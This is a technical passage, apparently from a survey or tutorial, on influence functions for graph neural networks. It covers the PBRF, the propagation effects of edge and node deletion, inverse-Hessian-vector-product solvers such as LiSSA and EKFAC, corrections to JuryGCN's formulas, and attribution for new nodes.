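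The PBRF has since become a common target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it because it is well defined for networks that are not fully trained and have more weights than the data can determine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes it as a classical approach.

### Parameter shift and propagation effect for edges

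Heo and colleagues adapted the PBRF to graph networks. Their formula includes the propagation effect, which Chen and colleagues' formula omits, and it also covers adding an edge.

Let $G'$ be the graph after one edge $\{u,v\}$ has been deleted or added. The objective keeps the Bregman and damping terms, both measured on the original graph. In place of a single node's loss, the middle term is now

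$$\varepsilon\sum_j\big[\ell_j(\theta, G) - \ell_j(\theta, G')\big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes each training node's old loss and adds its new one, the same exchange Chen and colleagues used for SGC.

The output $f(\theta, G)$ depends on $\varepsilon$ through both the weights and the graph. Heo and colleagues treat the two entries for the edge in the adjacency matrix $A$, which records a link as 1 and its absence as 0, as quantities that can change gradually. The chain rule then gives

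$$f(\theta', G') - f(\theta_s, G) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\nabla_\theta f^\top B^{-1}\sum_j\big[\nabla\ell_j(\theta_s, G) - \nabla\ell_j(\theta_s, G')\big]}_{\text{parameter shift}} + \underbrace{s\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vu}}\right)}_{\text{propagation effect}},$$

where $\theta'$ are the new weights, $s$ is $-1$ for a deletion and $+1$ for an addition, and the derivatives of $f$ are for the original graph and weights.

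The propagation term estimates the effect of deleting or adding an edge by extending a slope across the full change in edge weight, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, which can cause a large error. In the path $a - b - c$ with features 2, 0 and 4, if the edge $a$–$b$ has weight $t$, the smoothed feature of $a$ is $2/(1+t)$. Deleting the edge raises this value from 1 to 2, but the slope at $t = 1$ predicts a rise of only 0.5. For a single edge, running the trained model on the edited graph avoids this error. The derivative is more useful for screening many edges, since one backward pass computes it for all of them.

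#### Results on Cora

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on a four-layer GCN, using three measures. The first was the loss on the validation papers. The second was over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes as it passes through the network. They measured it by how much the final node vectors change when the features of nodes exactly four steps away are set to zero. The third was Dirichlet energy, the average squared distance between the final vectors of linked nodes. A low value means the network has made neighbouring nodes nearly indistinguishable.

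For each edit, they compared the estimated change with an actual one, and did the same for the earlier graph formula of Chen and colleagues and GIF. The correlations were:

| Output | Earlier graph formula | Formula with PBRF and propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Over-squashing | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Dirichlet energy | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The new formula's correlations were also 0.80 or higher for two other kinds of graph network on Cora and for the GCN on four other datasets.

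The parameter shift and the propagation effect were similar in size but almost uncorrelated across edges, with correlations of −0.07 for validation loss, 0.01 for over-squashing and −0.09 for Dirichlet energy. Neither effect can therefore be predicted from the other, and an estimate that omits either misses a large part of the total.

### Retraining or local fine-tuning

The two columns of correlations use different reference values. For their own formula, Heo and colleagues started from the trained weights and minimised the PBRF objective. For the earlier formula, they retrained on the edited graph from the original starting weights, which is a harder test. The correlation of 0.95 shows that the new formula predicts the result of local fine-tuning. Heo and colleagues did not test whether it also predicts the result of retraining from scratch, and Bae and colleagues' results for other networks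 give reason to doubt that it does.

The missing propagation term can explain only part of the earlier formula's low correlations. If the parameter shift and the propagation effect are equally large and unrelated, a perfect estimate of the parameter shift alone would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the total. The further drop to 0.09 or 0.14 must have another cause. The most likely cause is that retraining from scratch moved the weights in ways that no calculation around the old weights could predict. The new formula might have done much worse on the same test.

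Using the PBRF as the reference is also somewhat circular, because the researcher chooses the damping strength, which appears in both the target and the estimate. Stronger damping keeps the weights closer to $\theta_s$, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate but moves the target further from retraining. A higher correlation with the PBRF can therefore come from a target that is easier to approximate.

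#### The case for the local question

Bae and colleagues reply that people often want an answer to the local question. Retraining a partly trained network mixes the effect of removing an example with the unwanted effect of training for longer. Retraining from scratch also gives no single answer for a network with many minima, unless one averages over many runs. Uses such as finding mislabelled examples don't depend on an exact match with retraining.

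*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument based on what the investigator can access. Someone who downloads a finished model may be unable to repeat its training, so they can't find out how much an example contributed. They can still ask how sensitive the final model is to that example. But Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's unusual objective was designed to be closer to influence functions. As a more neutral reference, they propose training the final model further with the ordinary loss, once on all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference over many random orders of the data.

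The tests of this reference covered tables of data, images and text, with 100 random orders for each comparison. Multiplying the gradients of the training example and the query, without a Hessian, often matched the results well at first but became less accurate as training continued. Most influence estimates stayed about equally accurate throughout but never reached the highest accuracy of the simpler method. Both did much worse on images and text than on tables. Using the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, with the same solver, gave consistently worse results. This supports the choice of the Gauss-Newton matrix, but the tests as a whole show that high agreement with the PBRF does not carry over to ordinary further training.

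Wei and colleagues also derive a formula that allows for unfinished training. If $\Delta\theta$ is the shift that further training on all the data would cause, the estimated effect of removal is

$$\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s) + \nabla^2\ell_i(\theta_s)\,\Delta\theta\big),$$

with damping added to $H$ where necessary. The extra term estimates what the example's gradient will be once training has finished. In the example with the mean, $\Delta\theta = 2$ changes the gradient for the 3 from −1 to +1 and the estimate from −0.25 to +0.25, which has the same sign as the effect of full retraining. They left this term out of their main experiments, as earlier methods do, so its value for real networks is still uncertain.

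Even ordinary further training is predictable only up to a point. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* examines five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions and shows how to address most of them. The remaining serious problem is parameter divergence, the tendency of models trained on slightly different data to drift apart.

The better target depends on the use. To check why a particular trained model misclassifies a paper, the local question is reasonable and has a definite answer. A user who asks what a classifier would predict if they had never joined the network is asking about retraining, and a PBRF estimate of that effect may even have the wrong sign.

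### Extending the formula to a deleted node

Heo and colleagues derive and test their formula only for edges. The extension to nodes below follows the same steps.

Deleting node $i$ removes all its edges, and also its loss term if it has a training label. We therefore replace the middle term of the objective with $\varepsilon$ times the same combination of losses as for SGC.

Differentiating as before gives the parameter shift

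$$\theta' - \theta_s \approx \frac{1}{N}B^{-1}\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{1}_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s, G) - \sum_{j\neq i}\big[\nabla\ell_j(\theta_s, G\setminus i) - \nabla\ell_j(\theta_s, G)\big].$$

The propagation effect is $P_i = f(\theta_s, G\setminus i) - f(\theta_s, G)$. One can calculate it exactly by running the trained model without the node, or approximate it by adding up the edge derivatives:

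$$P_i \approx -\sum_{u\in N(i)}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ui}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{iu}}\right).$$

The approximation works because a node without edges sends no messages to the rest of the graph. It requires that $f$ not include the deleted node's own prediction. The four interventions then have these estimates:

| Intervention | Estimated change in $f$ |
|---|---|
| Label removal | $\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(\theta_s, G)^\top B^{-1}\,\mathbb{1}_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s, G)$ |
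| Training-only deletion | $\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(\theta_s, G)^\top B^{-1}\Delta_i$ |
| Full deletion | $\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(\theta_s, G\setminus i)^\top B^{-1}\Delta_i + P_i$ |
| Prediction-only deletion | $P_i$ |

For full deletion, we take the gradient of $f$ on the smaller graph, because the new weights act on the new message paths. Using the gradient from the original graph, as Heo and colleagues do for edges, would omit the interaction between the change in weights and the change in message paths.

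Adding up Heo and colleagues' estimates for each of the deleted node's edges would give a different result from estimating the node's deletion as a whole. If two of the edges lead towards the same training node, removing both generally doesn't change that node's gradient by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. And if the deleted node has a training label, removing its edges one by one changes its loss but leaves that loss in the training objective.

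Damping matters more for deletion than for label removal. In a GCN on Cora, a training node's original gradient lies entirely within the at most 840 directions that have curvature before damping is added. The gradients on the smaller graph can also point in other directions, where $B^{-1}$ divides by $\gamma$. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies that part of the estimated shift by ten. Heo and colleagues chose among four damping values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so their choice could considerably change the size of a node's score, and perhaps its rank.

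As with SGC, the linear approximation is likely to be less reliable for nodes with many links. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply when they removed more training examples at once, and deleting a hub can replace the losses of many training nodes. Training has converged in the path example, so the PBRF without damping gives the same answer as retraining, and the formula still overstates the change by a factor of four. Recomputing the Gauss-Newton matrix on the smaller graph, without the deleted node's term, corrects this, as the Newton step does for SGC, although in a GCN the correction would be approximate.

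## The cost of the inverse Hessian

Computing an influence score for SGC requires inverting the Hessian. For a GCN, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian because it has no negative eigenvalues. With $N$ training nodes and $p$ parameters, forming and inverting either matrix takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations, by Koh and Liang's count.

### Parameters, memory and operations

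A matrix entry in double precision takes 8 bytes. SGC on Cora has 10,038 parameters, including one constant term per class, so its Hessian has $10{,}038^2$ entries, about 101 million, and fills 0.81 GB. The same arithmetic for other models, with 16 hidden units in each GCN, gives:

| Model | Parameters | Matrix | $Np^2$ | $p^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC, Cora | 1,433 × 7 + 7 = 10,038 | 0.81 GB | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
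| SGC, Citeseer | 3,703 × 6 + 6 = 22,224 | 3.95 GB | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| GCN, Cora | 1,433 × 16 + 16 + 16 × 7 + 7 = 23,063 | 4.26 GB | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| GCN, Reddit | 602 × 16 + 16 + 16 × 41 + 41 = 10,345 | 0.86 GB | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The size of the Hessian depends on the numbers of features, hidden units and classes, but not on the number of nodes. Reddit has 86 times as many nodes as Cora, yet its GCN has fewer than half as many parameters. A larger training set makes the Hessian slower to form, but no larger.

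A processor that does 100 billion operations a second would invert the SGC matrix for Cora in about ten seconds and the GCN matrix in about two minutes. Memory is often the tighter limit, especially on a graphics card. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix would fill 8 TB. Halving the hidden units cuts the matrix to about a quarter of its size. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025) uses influence scores to find wrong labels. One of its experiments computed them on a GCN with only eight hidden units, which allowed everything to run on a 6 GB card.

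When labels are scarce, there is an exact way around the large inverse. Cora's 140 training papers contribute curvature in at most 840 directions, so we can write the Hessian as $\lambda I + UU^\top$, where $U$ has at most 840 columns. The Woodbury identity, a general form of the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

$$(\lambda I + UU^\top)^{-1}v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[v - U\,(\lambda I + U^\top U)^{-1}\,U^\top v\Big].$$

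The only matrix left to invert is 840 × 840, and $U$ takes 67 MB for SGC. The identity also works for the GCN's Gauss-Newton matrix, with the damping $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. The saving shrinks as labels are added. Kumar and Hemachandra train on 1,204 Cora papers, which can contribute curvature in 7,224 directions. With that many directions, $U$ for the 23,063-parameter GCN would take 1.3 GB.

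### Hessian-vector products

An influence score needs only the inverse Hessian applied to a gradient, not the inverse itself. Iterative methods find this vector by multiplying the Hessian by a series of trial vectors. A program can compute each product without ever forming the matrix, because

$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta)^\top v\big).$$

To multiply the Hessian by a fixed vector $v$, we compute the gradient, take its dot product with $v$, and differentiate the result again. For one training example, this takes about as long as computing a gradient, so a product over all $N$ training examples takes on the order of $Np$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters. For SGC on Cora, each vector takes 80 kB to store.

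In SGC one can write the product out. If $V$ is a trial vector arranged like the weight matrix $\Theta$, then

$$HV = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in V_{\text{train}}} z_j\,\big(R_j V^\top z_j\big)^\top + \lambda V, \qquad R_j = \mathrm{diag}(p_j) - p_j p_j^\top.$$

The product $V^\top z_j$ is the change in node $j$'s seven class scores when the weights move along $V$. Multiplying it by the 7 × 7 matrix $R_j$ gives the change in the class probabilities, and taking the product of that with $z_j$ gives the change in the gradient.

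The Gauss-Newton product for a GCN follows the same three steps and uses backpropagation for the last. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimate the first step by running the network at two slightly different settings of the weights and comparing the class scores. Their product takes three forward passes and one backward pass, which is practical for language models with seven billion parameters on four graphics cards.

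The price is that no inverse is left over for the next vector, so the order of the calculation matters. To rank all training nodes for one query, Koh and Liang first solve for

$$s_q = H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat\theta)$$

and then take the dot product of $s_q$ with each training node's gradient. This takes one solve instead of $N$. The trick fails for self-influence, a node's influence on its own loss, because every node then brings its own vector. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), which tests its methods on self-influence, counts the full iterative cost again for each example examined.

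### Conjugate gradients

Applying the inverse Hessian to $v$ is the same as finding the lowest point of a quadratic bowl:

$$H^{-1}v = \arg\min_t\ \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t\Big).$$

The conjugate gradient method minimizes this quadratic function, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product. In exact arithmetic the method finishes in at most $p$ steps, and in fewer if eigenvalues repeat. On Cora all but 840 of the eigenvalues equal the penalty or the damping, so 841 steps are enough, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

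Conjugate gradients require a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, and every step goes through all the training data. Random batches work poorly because the method needs accurate Hessian-vector products to choose its search directions. The full passes hardly matter with 140 training nodes, and conjugate gradients are a sensible default for a graph of Cora's size. A method that tolerates sampling becomes attractive with 152,000 training posts.

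### LiSSA

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) uses the matrix version of the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$. To apply the inverse of $G + \gamma I$ to $v$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix or a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_t = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G_t + \gamma I)\big)\,r_{t-1}.$$

Here $\tilde G_t$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random batch of training nodes, $\gamma$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is the scale. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the recursion approaches $\alpha^{-1}(G+\gamma I)^{-1}v$, so the final result has to be multiplied by $\alpha$. Klochkov and Liu leave this factor out when they first state the recursion, but their later version is correct. With $\alpha = 0.001$, omitting the factor would make every score a thousand times too large without changing the ranking.

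*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on the convex quadratic objective above. The scale is therefore a learning rate and causes the same difficulties as learning rates usually do.

#### Scale

The earlier path example, with nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, had a single weight and a curvature of 2.5, so the correct inverse is 0.4. We start the recursion from zero and multiply each result by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ this gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and the swings keep growing. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving the error each time. The recursion is guaranteed to converge on average if $\alpha$ is below $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\gamma)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$.

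#### Damping and the number of steps

The direction of highest curvature limits the scale $\alpha$, and the direction of lowest curvature then determines how many steps the recursion needs. Where $G$ has no curvature, each step multiplies the error by only $1-\alpha\gamma$, so the number of steps grows with $1/(\alpha\gamma)$ and roughly doubles when the damping $\gamma$ is halved.

Stopping early has a predictable effect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that after $J$ steps the result is approximately

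$$\Big(G + \Big(\gamma + \frac{1}{\alpha J}\Big)I\Big)^{-1}v.$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the unintended damping is 0.01, ten times the chosen amount. In a flat direction, the inverse should multiply the vector by 1,000, but the recursion multiplies it by only about 95. In a GCN on Cora, both the unintended and the chosen damping matter more for node deletion than for label removal.

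#### Batch size

Koh and Liang sampled one training example per step. On handwritten digits, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each and got accurate scores from 50,000 draws, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

Small batches can also make LiSSA diverge. Suppose one node in ten has a curvature of 10 and the rest have none, so the average is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no damping, the error stays the same in nine steps out of ten and is multiplied by −4 in the tenth. The average factor is 0.5, which looks like convergence, but the average squared factor is 2.5, so the typical size of the error grows. Klochkov and Liu prove that LiSSA converges if the batch size is at least

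$$C\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $C$ is a constant of about 2. The proof assumes that the variation between batches shrinks in proportion to their size, as they found in their tests.

### Setting LiSSA without trial and error

Researchers had often dismissed LiSSA as unreliable for deep networks and hard to tune. Klochkov and Liu argue that its scale, batch size and number of steps can be calculated from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace. They estimate these two quantities from a limited number of Hessian-vector products, then run LiSSA once. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, this gives a scale of 0.003, batches of at least 100 images and at least 150 steps. For Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, it gives a scale of 0.0002, batches of 200 tokens and 2,000 steps. They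 confirmed the approach by comparing the scores with the PBRF.

These step counts assume a damping of 5. Heo and colleagues used at most 0.1 for their graph networks. At ResNet-18's scale, a damping of 0.01 would raise the count from about 150 to about 67,000. The count depends on the damping relative to the largest eigenvalue, which may be far smaller in a GCN, so one should measure that eigenvalue before copying any of these numbers. The step rule, $2/(\alpha\gamma)$, leaves about 14% of the starting error in the flattest directions.

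### Kronecker-factored approximations

A different approach simplifies the matrix until it is easy to invert. In SGC, each training node adds the block $z_jz_j^\top \otimes R_j$ to the Hessian, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_jz_j^\top \otimes R_j \;\approx\; \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_jz_j^\top\Big) \otimes \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

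The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. Before damping, SGC on Cora therefore requires inverting only two matrices, one with 1,434 rows and one with 7. They take 16 MB instead of 806 MB for the full Hessian, and inverting them takes about 340 times fewer operations. For networks with several layers, the method also ignores the curvature between layers.

The Kronecker approximation ignores the connection between a node's features and the model's confidence in its prediction for that node. Take a two-class model with two training nodes. The first has features (1, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.5, and the second has features (0, 1) and a probability of 0.9. Their values of $p(1-p)$ are 0.25 and 0.09, and averaging over the two nodes gives true curvatures of 0.125 and 0.045. The approximation gives 0.085 for both, so it overstates the first node's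 effect and understates the second's, each by almost half. EKFAC refines the approximation by re-estimating the curvature along each of its directions, which can correct the error in this example but not in general.

More computing time does not remove this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It follows LiSSA's recursion but multiplies each step by the EKFAC inverse, so that flat directions no longer lag far behind steep ones:

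$$r_{t} = r_{t-1} - \alpha\,(G_{\text{EKFAC}} + \tilde\gamma I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t + \gamma I)\,r_{t-1} - v\big],$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the damping for EKFAC. From a start at zero, with $\alpha = 1$ and equal damping, the first step gives the plain EKFAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a learning rate of 0.01 worked in all four tasks where they compared it with the plain recursion. The plain recursion needed rates from 0.01 to 1, depending on the task, and can take thousands of steps.

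#### Does a more accurate solution give better scores?

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained models on 100 random halves of the training data and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. ASTRA scored higher than EKFAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was for a convolutional image network, where ASTRA's LDS was about 0.6 and EKFAC's was 0.25 when averaging over several trained models. Scores fell when they kept only the high-curvature directions, so the slow, flat directions hold useful information.

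This seems to conflict with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error was a minor part of the difference from retraining. But they compared individual retrained models, where random variation is large. The LDS averages outputs over several training runs, which reduces that variation and makes an inaccurate inverse easier to detect. EKFAC's bias is also a different error from the one caused by stopping an iterative solver early.

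None of these tests used a graph network. Convolutional layers are hard for EKFAC, which needs extra assumptions because the same weights act at many positions in an image. A GCN's first layer likewise applies the same weights to every node in a neighbourhood, so its gradient for one training node is a sum over many nodes. The Kronecker approximation may therefore do poorly on GCNs too. On small graphs, the exact methods above make it unnecessary.

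### The extra cost of edges

For independent data, most of the computation goes into the inverse rather than the gradients. Gradients can take more computation on a graph, because in a two-layer GCN the loss of one training node depends on every node within two steps. This is usually manageable on Cora, where papers have four neighbours on average. Reddit has about 115 million edges for 233,000 posts, an average of at least 490 neighbours per post, so two steps can reach a large part of the graph. LiSSA's small batches therefore save less computation than they would for images, because sampling one post can require processing thousands of others. SGC avoids this problem by precomputing its features.

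Label-removal scores do not need a separate gradient for each node. Once $s_q$ is known, its dot product with a node's gradient is the rate at which that node's loss changes as the weights move along $s_q$. For a small number $\delta$, therefore,

$$\mathcal{I}(i,q) \approx \frac{\ell_i(\hat\theta + \delta s_q) - \ell_i(\hat\theta - \delta s_q)}{2\delta N}.$$

Two forward passes over the graph give the losses of all training nodes at once, and so all their scores.

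Node deletion has no such shortcut, because each candidate leaves behind a different graph. One can solve for $s_q$ once, as Heo and colleagues do for edges, but must recompute the gradient differences in $\Delta_i$ for every candidate. Their formula sums over all training nodes, but the gradients change only for nodes within $K+1$ steps of the deleted node, so a program can skip the rest. Kumar and Hemachandra likewise note that they invert the Hessian only once, but that the gradient term takes much more computation than it does for independent data.

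The amount of computation depends largely on the number of labels. If every node has four links and there are no loops, $4 + 12 + 36 = 52$ other nodes lie within three steps of any node. Two or three of these would be training nodes with Cora's usual 140 labels, and about 23 with the 1,204 labels used by Kumar and Hemachandra. Hubs in real graphs have many more nodes within three steps. Unlabelled nodes are also candidates for deletion, so a full ranking on Cora requires repeating the calculation for 2,708 papers instead of 140. Extra layers widen the affected area, and Heo and colleagues list deep graph networks as an unsolved problem for their method.

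### JuryGCN

Kang, Zhou and Tong (2022), in *JuryGCN*, apply this machinery to a GCN to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. They use the jackknife, a statistical method that leaves out one observation at a time and records how much the result varies. If a node's prediction changes a lot, or if the models predict their left-out nodes badly, the uncertainty is high. To score a node $u$, the algorithm does the following for each training node $i$:

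1. It computes the gradient of $i$'s loss and arranges the derivatives for all layers in one long vector.
2. It estimates the inverse Hessian applied to this vector with LiSSA's recursion, drawing a new batch of training nodes at each step.
3. It shifts the weights by the estimated effect of leaving out $i$'s loss term.
4. It runs the GCN with the shifted weights and records the prediction for $u$ and the error $e_i$ on node $i$.

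After label removal, the algorithm takes the length of $u$'s vector of predicted probabilities under each set of weights. It subtracts $e_i$ from each length to get one list and adds $e_i$ to get another. The interval runs from a low quantile of the first list to a high quantile of the second, and its width is the uncertainty score. Using the length discards some information, since the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) favour opposite classes but have the same length.

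JuryGCN cannot use a single solve per query because it needs a full set of shifted weights for every training node. It is still much faster than retraining. Kang and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 130 times on Reddit, using 10,000 training labels and a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units.

#### Errors in the published formulas

The algorithm needs corrections before anyone reuses it. The formula for the influence of up-weighting a node lacks its minus sign, so the step for leaving the node out moves the weights in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 would raise the estimated mean from 4 to 5.5 instead of lowering it to 2.5. In a GCN, the shifted weights would usually fit the left-out node better than before, which would make $e_i$ too small and the intervals too narrow. The definition of the Hessian also divides by the number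 of training nodes twice, although the sampling algorithm does not.

The third error is more serious. The theorem for the Hessian sets every block within a single layer to zero, on the grounds that ReLU has no second derivative. This ignores the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The printed matrix contains only the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. For the earlier model with two weights, stopped at $u = v = \frac{1}{2}$, it is

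$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\frac{3}{4} \\ -\frac{3}{4} & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\frac{3}{4}$ and $-\frac{3}{4}$. For a two-layer GCN, every positive eigenvalue of such a matrix has a negative twin. The recursion grows without limit along the negative directions, whatever the scale, and JuryGCN's version has no damping to prevent this. Automatic differentiation gives the correct Hessian, and the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is safer still. Either one also avoids building a full matrix for each batch, as the printed algorithm does.

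#### What Kang and colleagues use the scores for

In active learning, the user starts with few labels and chooses which nodes to have labelled next. Kang and colleagues choose the most uncertain nodes. With 20 labels on Cora, their method reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for the best competing method and 40.5% for random choice. The advantage nearly disappeared with 100 labels, when their method and the best competing method both reached 75.5% and random choice reached 74.2%.

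The training procedure also recomputes the uncertainty of the training nodes every ten epochs and gives uncertain nodes more weight in the loss. This helped most when labels were scarce. With the usual number of labels on Cora, an ordinary GCN was slightly better. Both tests measure whether the uncertainty scores are useful. Neither compares the estimated model weights with those obtained by retraining, so the tests cannot show how accurate the underlying influence estimates are.

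## Explaining predictions for new nodes

A citation network can gain papers after a model is trained, and users may want to know which training nodes shaped the prediction for a new paper. With the usual influence-function procedure, each query requires solving a large linear system, a new node changes the graph, and the scores for one query provide no rule for the next. These difficulties can make influence functions seem unsuitable for new inputs, but they matter much less when the training set is small and the trained weights stay fixed.

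### Solving once per training node

The usual procedure solves for $s_q = B^{-1}\nabla f_q$ separately for each query $q$, where $B$ is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix or, for SGC, the Hessian. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite reports that this can take several hours for a single test example. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining may be faster when there are many queries, because it can reuse its stored models, and they list influence functions among the methods whose computation cannot be spread over queries.

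That classification depends on the order of the calculation. Because $B$ is symmetric,

$$\mathcal{I}(i,q) = \frac{1}{N}\big(B^{-1}\nabla f_q\big)^\top\nabla\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f_q^\top s_i, \qquad s_i = B^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

We can therefore solve for $s_i$ once for each training node and store the results. In their comparison, Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that influence functions store nothing between queries, while retraining stores a full set of weights for every training node. With the same amount of storage, influence functions can also spread their computation over many queries.

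For Cora's 140 training nodes and a GCN with 23,063 parameters, the stored vectors contain 3.2 million numbers, or 13 MB in single precision. Each new query then requires one gradient and 140 dot products. The same vectors work for any output, such as a loss, a margin or a class probability, whereas the usual order requires another solve for each output. They also give each training node's self-influence with one more dot product.

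The reversed order pays when the queries outnumber the training nodes. If every unlabelled paper in Cora is a query, 140 solves replace 2,568. On Reddit, 152,000 solves would replace 81,000 if every post outside the training set were a query, so the usual order is better. Storage grows too:

| Model and training set | Training nodes | Parameters | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora, usual labels | 140 | 23,063 | 13 MB |
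| GCN, Cora, 1,204 labels | 1,204 | 23,063 | 111 MB |
| GCN, Reddit | 152,000 | 10,345 | 6.3 GB |
| Network with a million parameters, Reddit | 152,000 | 1,000,000 | 608 GB |

In the last case, each query would also take 152 billion multiplications. Reversal is harder to justify for node deletion, even on Cora, because storing a vector for each of the 2,708 candidate papers takes 250 MB, and computing those vectors takes more solves than there are papers to query.

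Retraining the model makes the stored vectors obsolete, so the reversed order is worthwhile only if the model receives enough queries between retrainings. On Cora, a classifier retrained every night needs more than 140 queries a day to justify that order.

On a graph this small, even with the usual order of computation, we can reuse one exact factorisation for every query. With 840 columns, it takes 77 MB in single precision. Applying it to a new gradient takes about 40 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. A lengthy new solve for each query is mainly a problem with large models and iterative solvers.

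Retraining is also a strong alternative on Cora. The 141 runs take under ten minutes, and the saved models need the same 13 MB and also work for new nodes. Influence functions save more time when the training set is larger, or when random variation would require repeating each run many times.

### What a new node changes

Suppose a new paper arrives and cites papers already in the graph. Let $G$ be the training graph and $G^+$ the graph with the new paper. If nobody has retrained the model, the weights $\theta_s$, the matrix $B$ and the stored vectors $s_i$ all remain correct, because they describe a training run that took place on $G$. The label-removal score for the new paper is

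$$\mathcal{I}(i,q) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f_q(\theta_s, G^+)^\top B^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s, G).$$

The formula uses two graphs: the query's gradient must come from $G^+$, the only graph that contains the new paper, while the training node's gradient must come from $G$, even if the new paper is now its neighbour. For a two-layer GCN, the query's gradient requires only the features and link counts of nodes within two steps of the new paper. For SGC, the gradient of a raw class score is the new paper's smoothed feature vector.

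Confusing the training graph with the graph that includes the new node can reverse the sign of a score. In the earlier line $a - i - q$, the nodes have features 1, 3 and 2, the training labels of $a$ and $i$ are 4 and 8, and the trained weight is 3. A new node $r$ with feature 5 links to $i$. Its smoothed feature is $(5+3)/2 = 4$, so the model predicts 12. The stored estimate is that removing $i$'s label changes the weight by −0.5, which gives a score of −2 for $r$. The prediction actually changes by −4, and the earlier leverage correction doubles the estimate to match.

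A program that keeps a single growing graph might recompute $i$'s gradient on $G^+$, which wrongly treats $r$ as if it had been present during training. The smoothed feature of $i$ then rises from 2 to 2.75, and its prediction rises from 6 to 8.25, past its label of 8. The gradient changes from −4 to about +0.69, and the score for $r$, computed with the old curvature, becomes +0.34. We can avoid this error by saving either the training graph or the vectors $s_i$.

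For $r$, the four interventions on $i$ have these exact effects:

| Intervention on $i$ | Weight | $z_r$ | Prediction for $r$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 12 | |
| Label removal | 2 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Training-only deletion | 4 | 4 | 16 | +4 |
| Full deletion | 4 | 5 | 20 | +8 |
| Prediction-only deletion | 3 | 5 | 15 | +3 |

The weights are the same as in the original example, since the arrival of $r$ cannot alter the original training run or what it would have been without $i$. The column for $z_r$ is new. To estimate full deletion in a GCN, we can store $B^{-1}\Delta_i$ from the training graph, but the query's gradient and the propagation effect must come from $G^+\setminus i$:

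$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f_q(\theta_s, G^+\setminus i)^\top B^{-1}\Delta_i + f_q(\theta_s, G^+\setminus i) - f_q(\theta_s, G^+).$$

*Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (2022) also separates the parameter shift from the propagation effect and derives an upper bound on how much deleting a training node changes the representations of nearby test nodes. After a new node arrives, only the effects at prediction time need updating.

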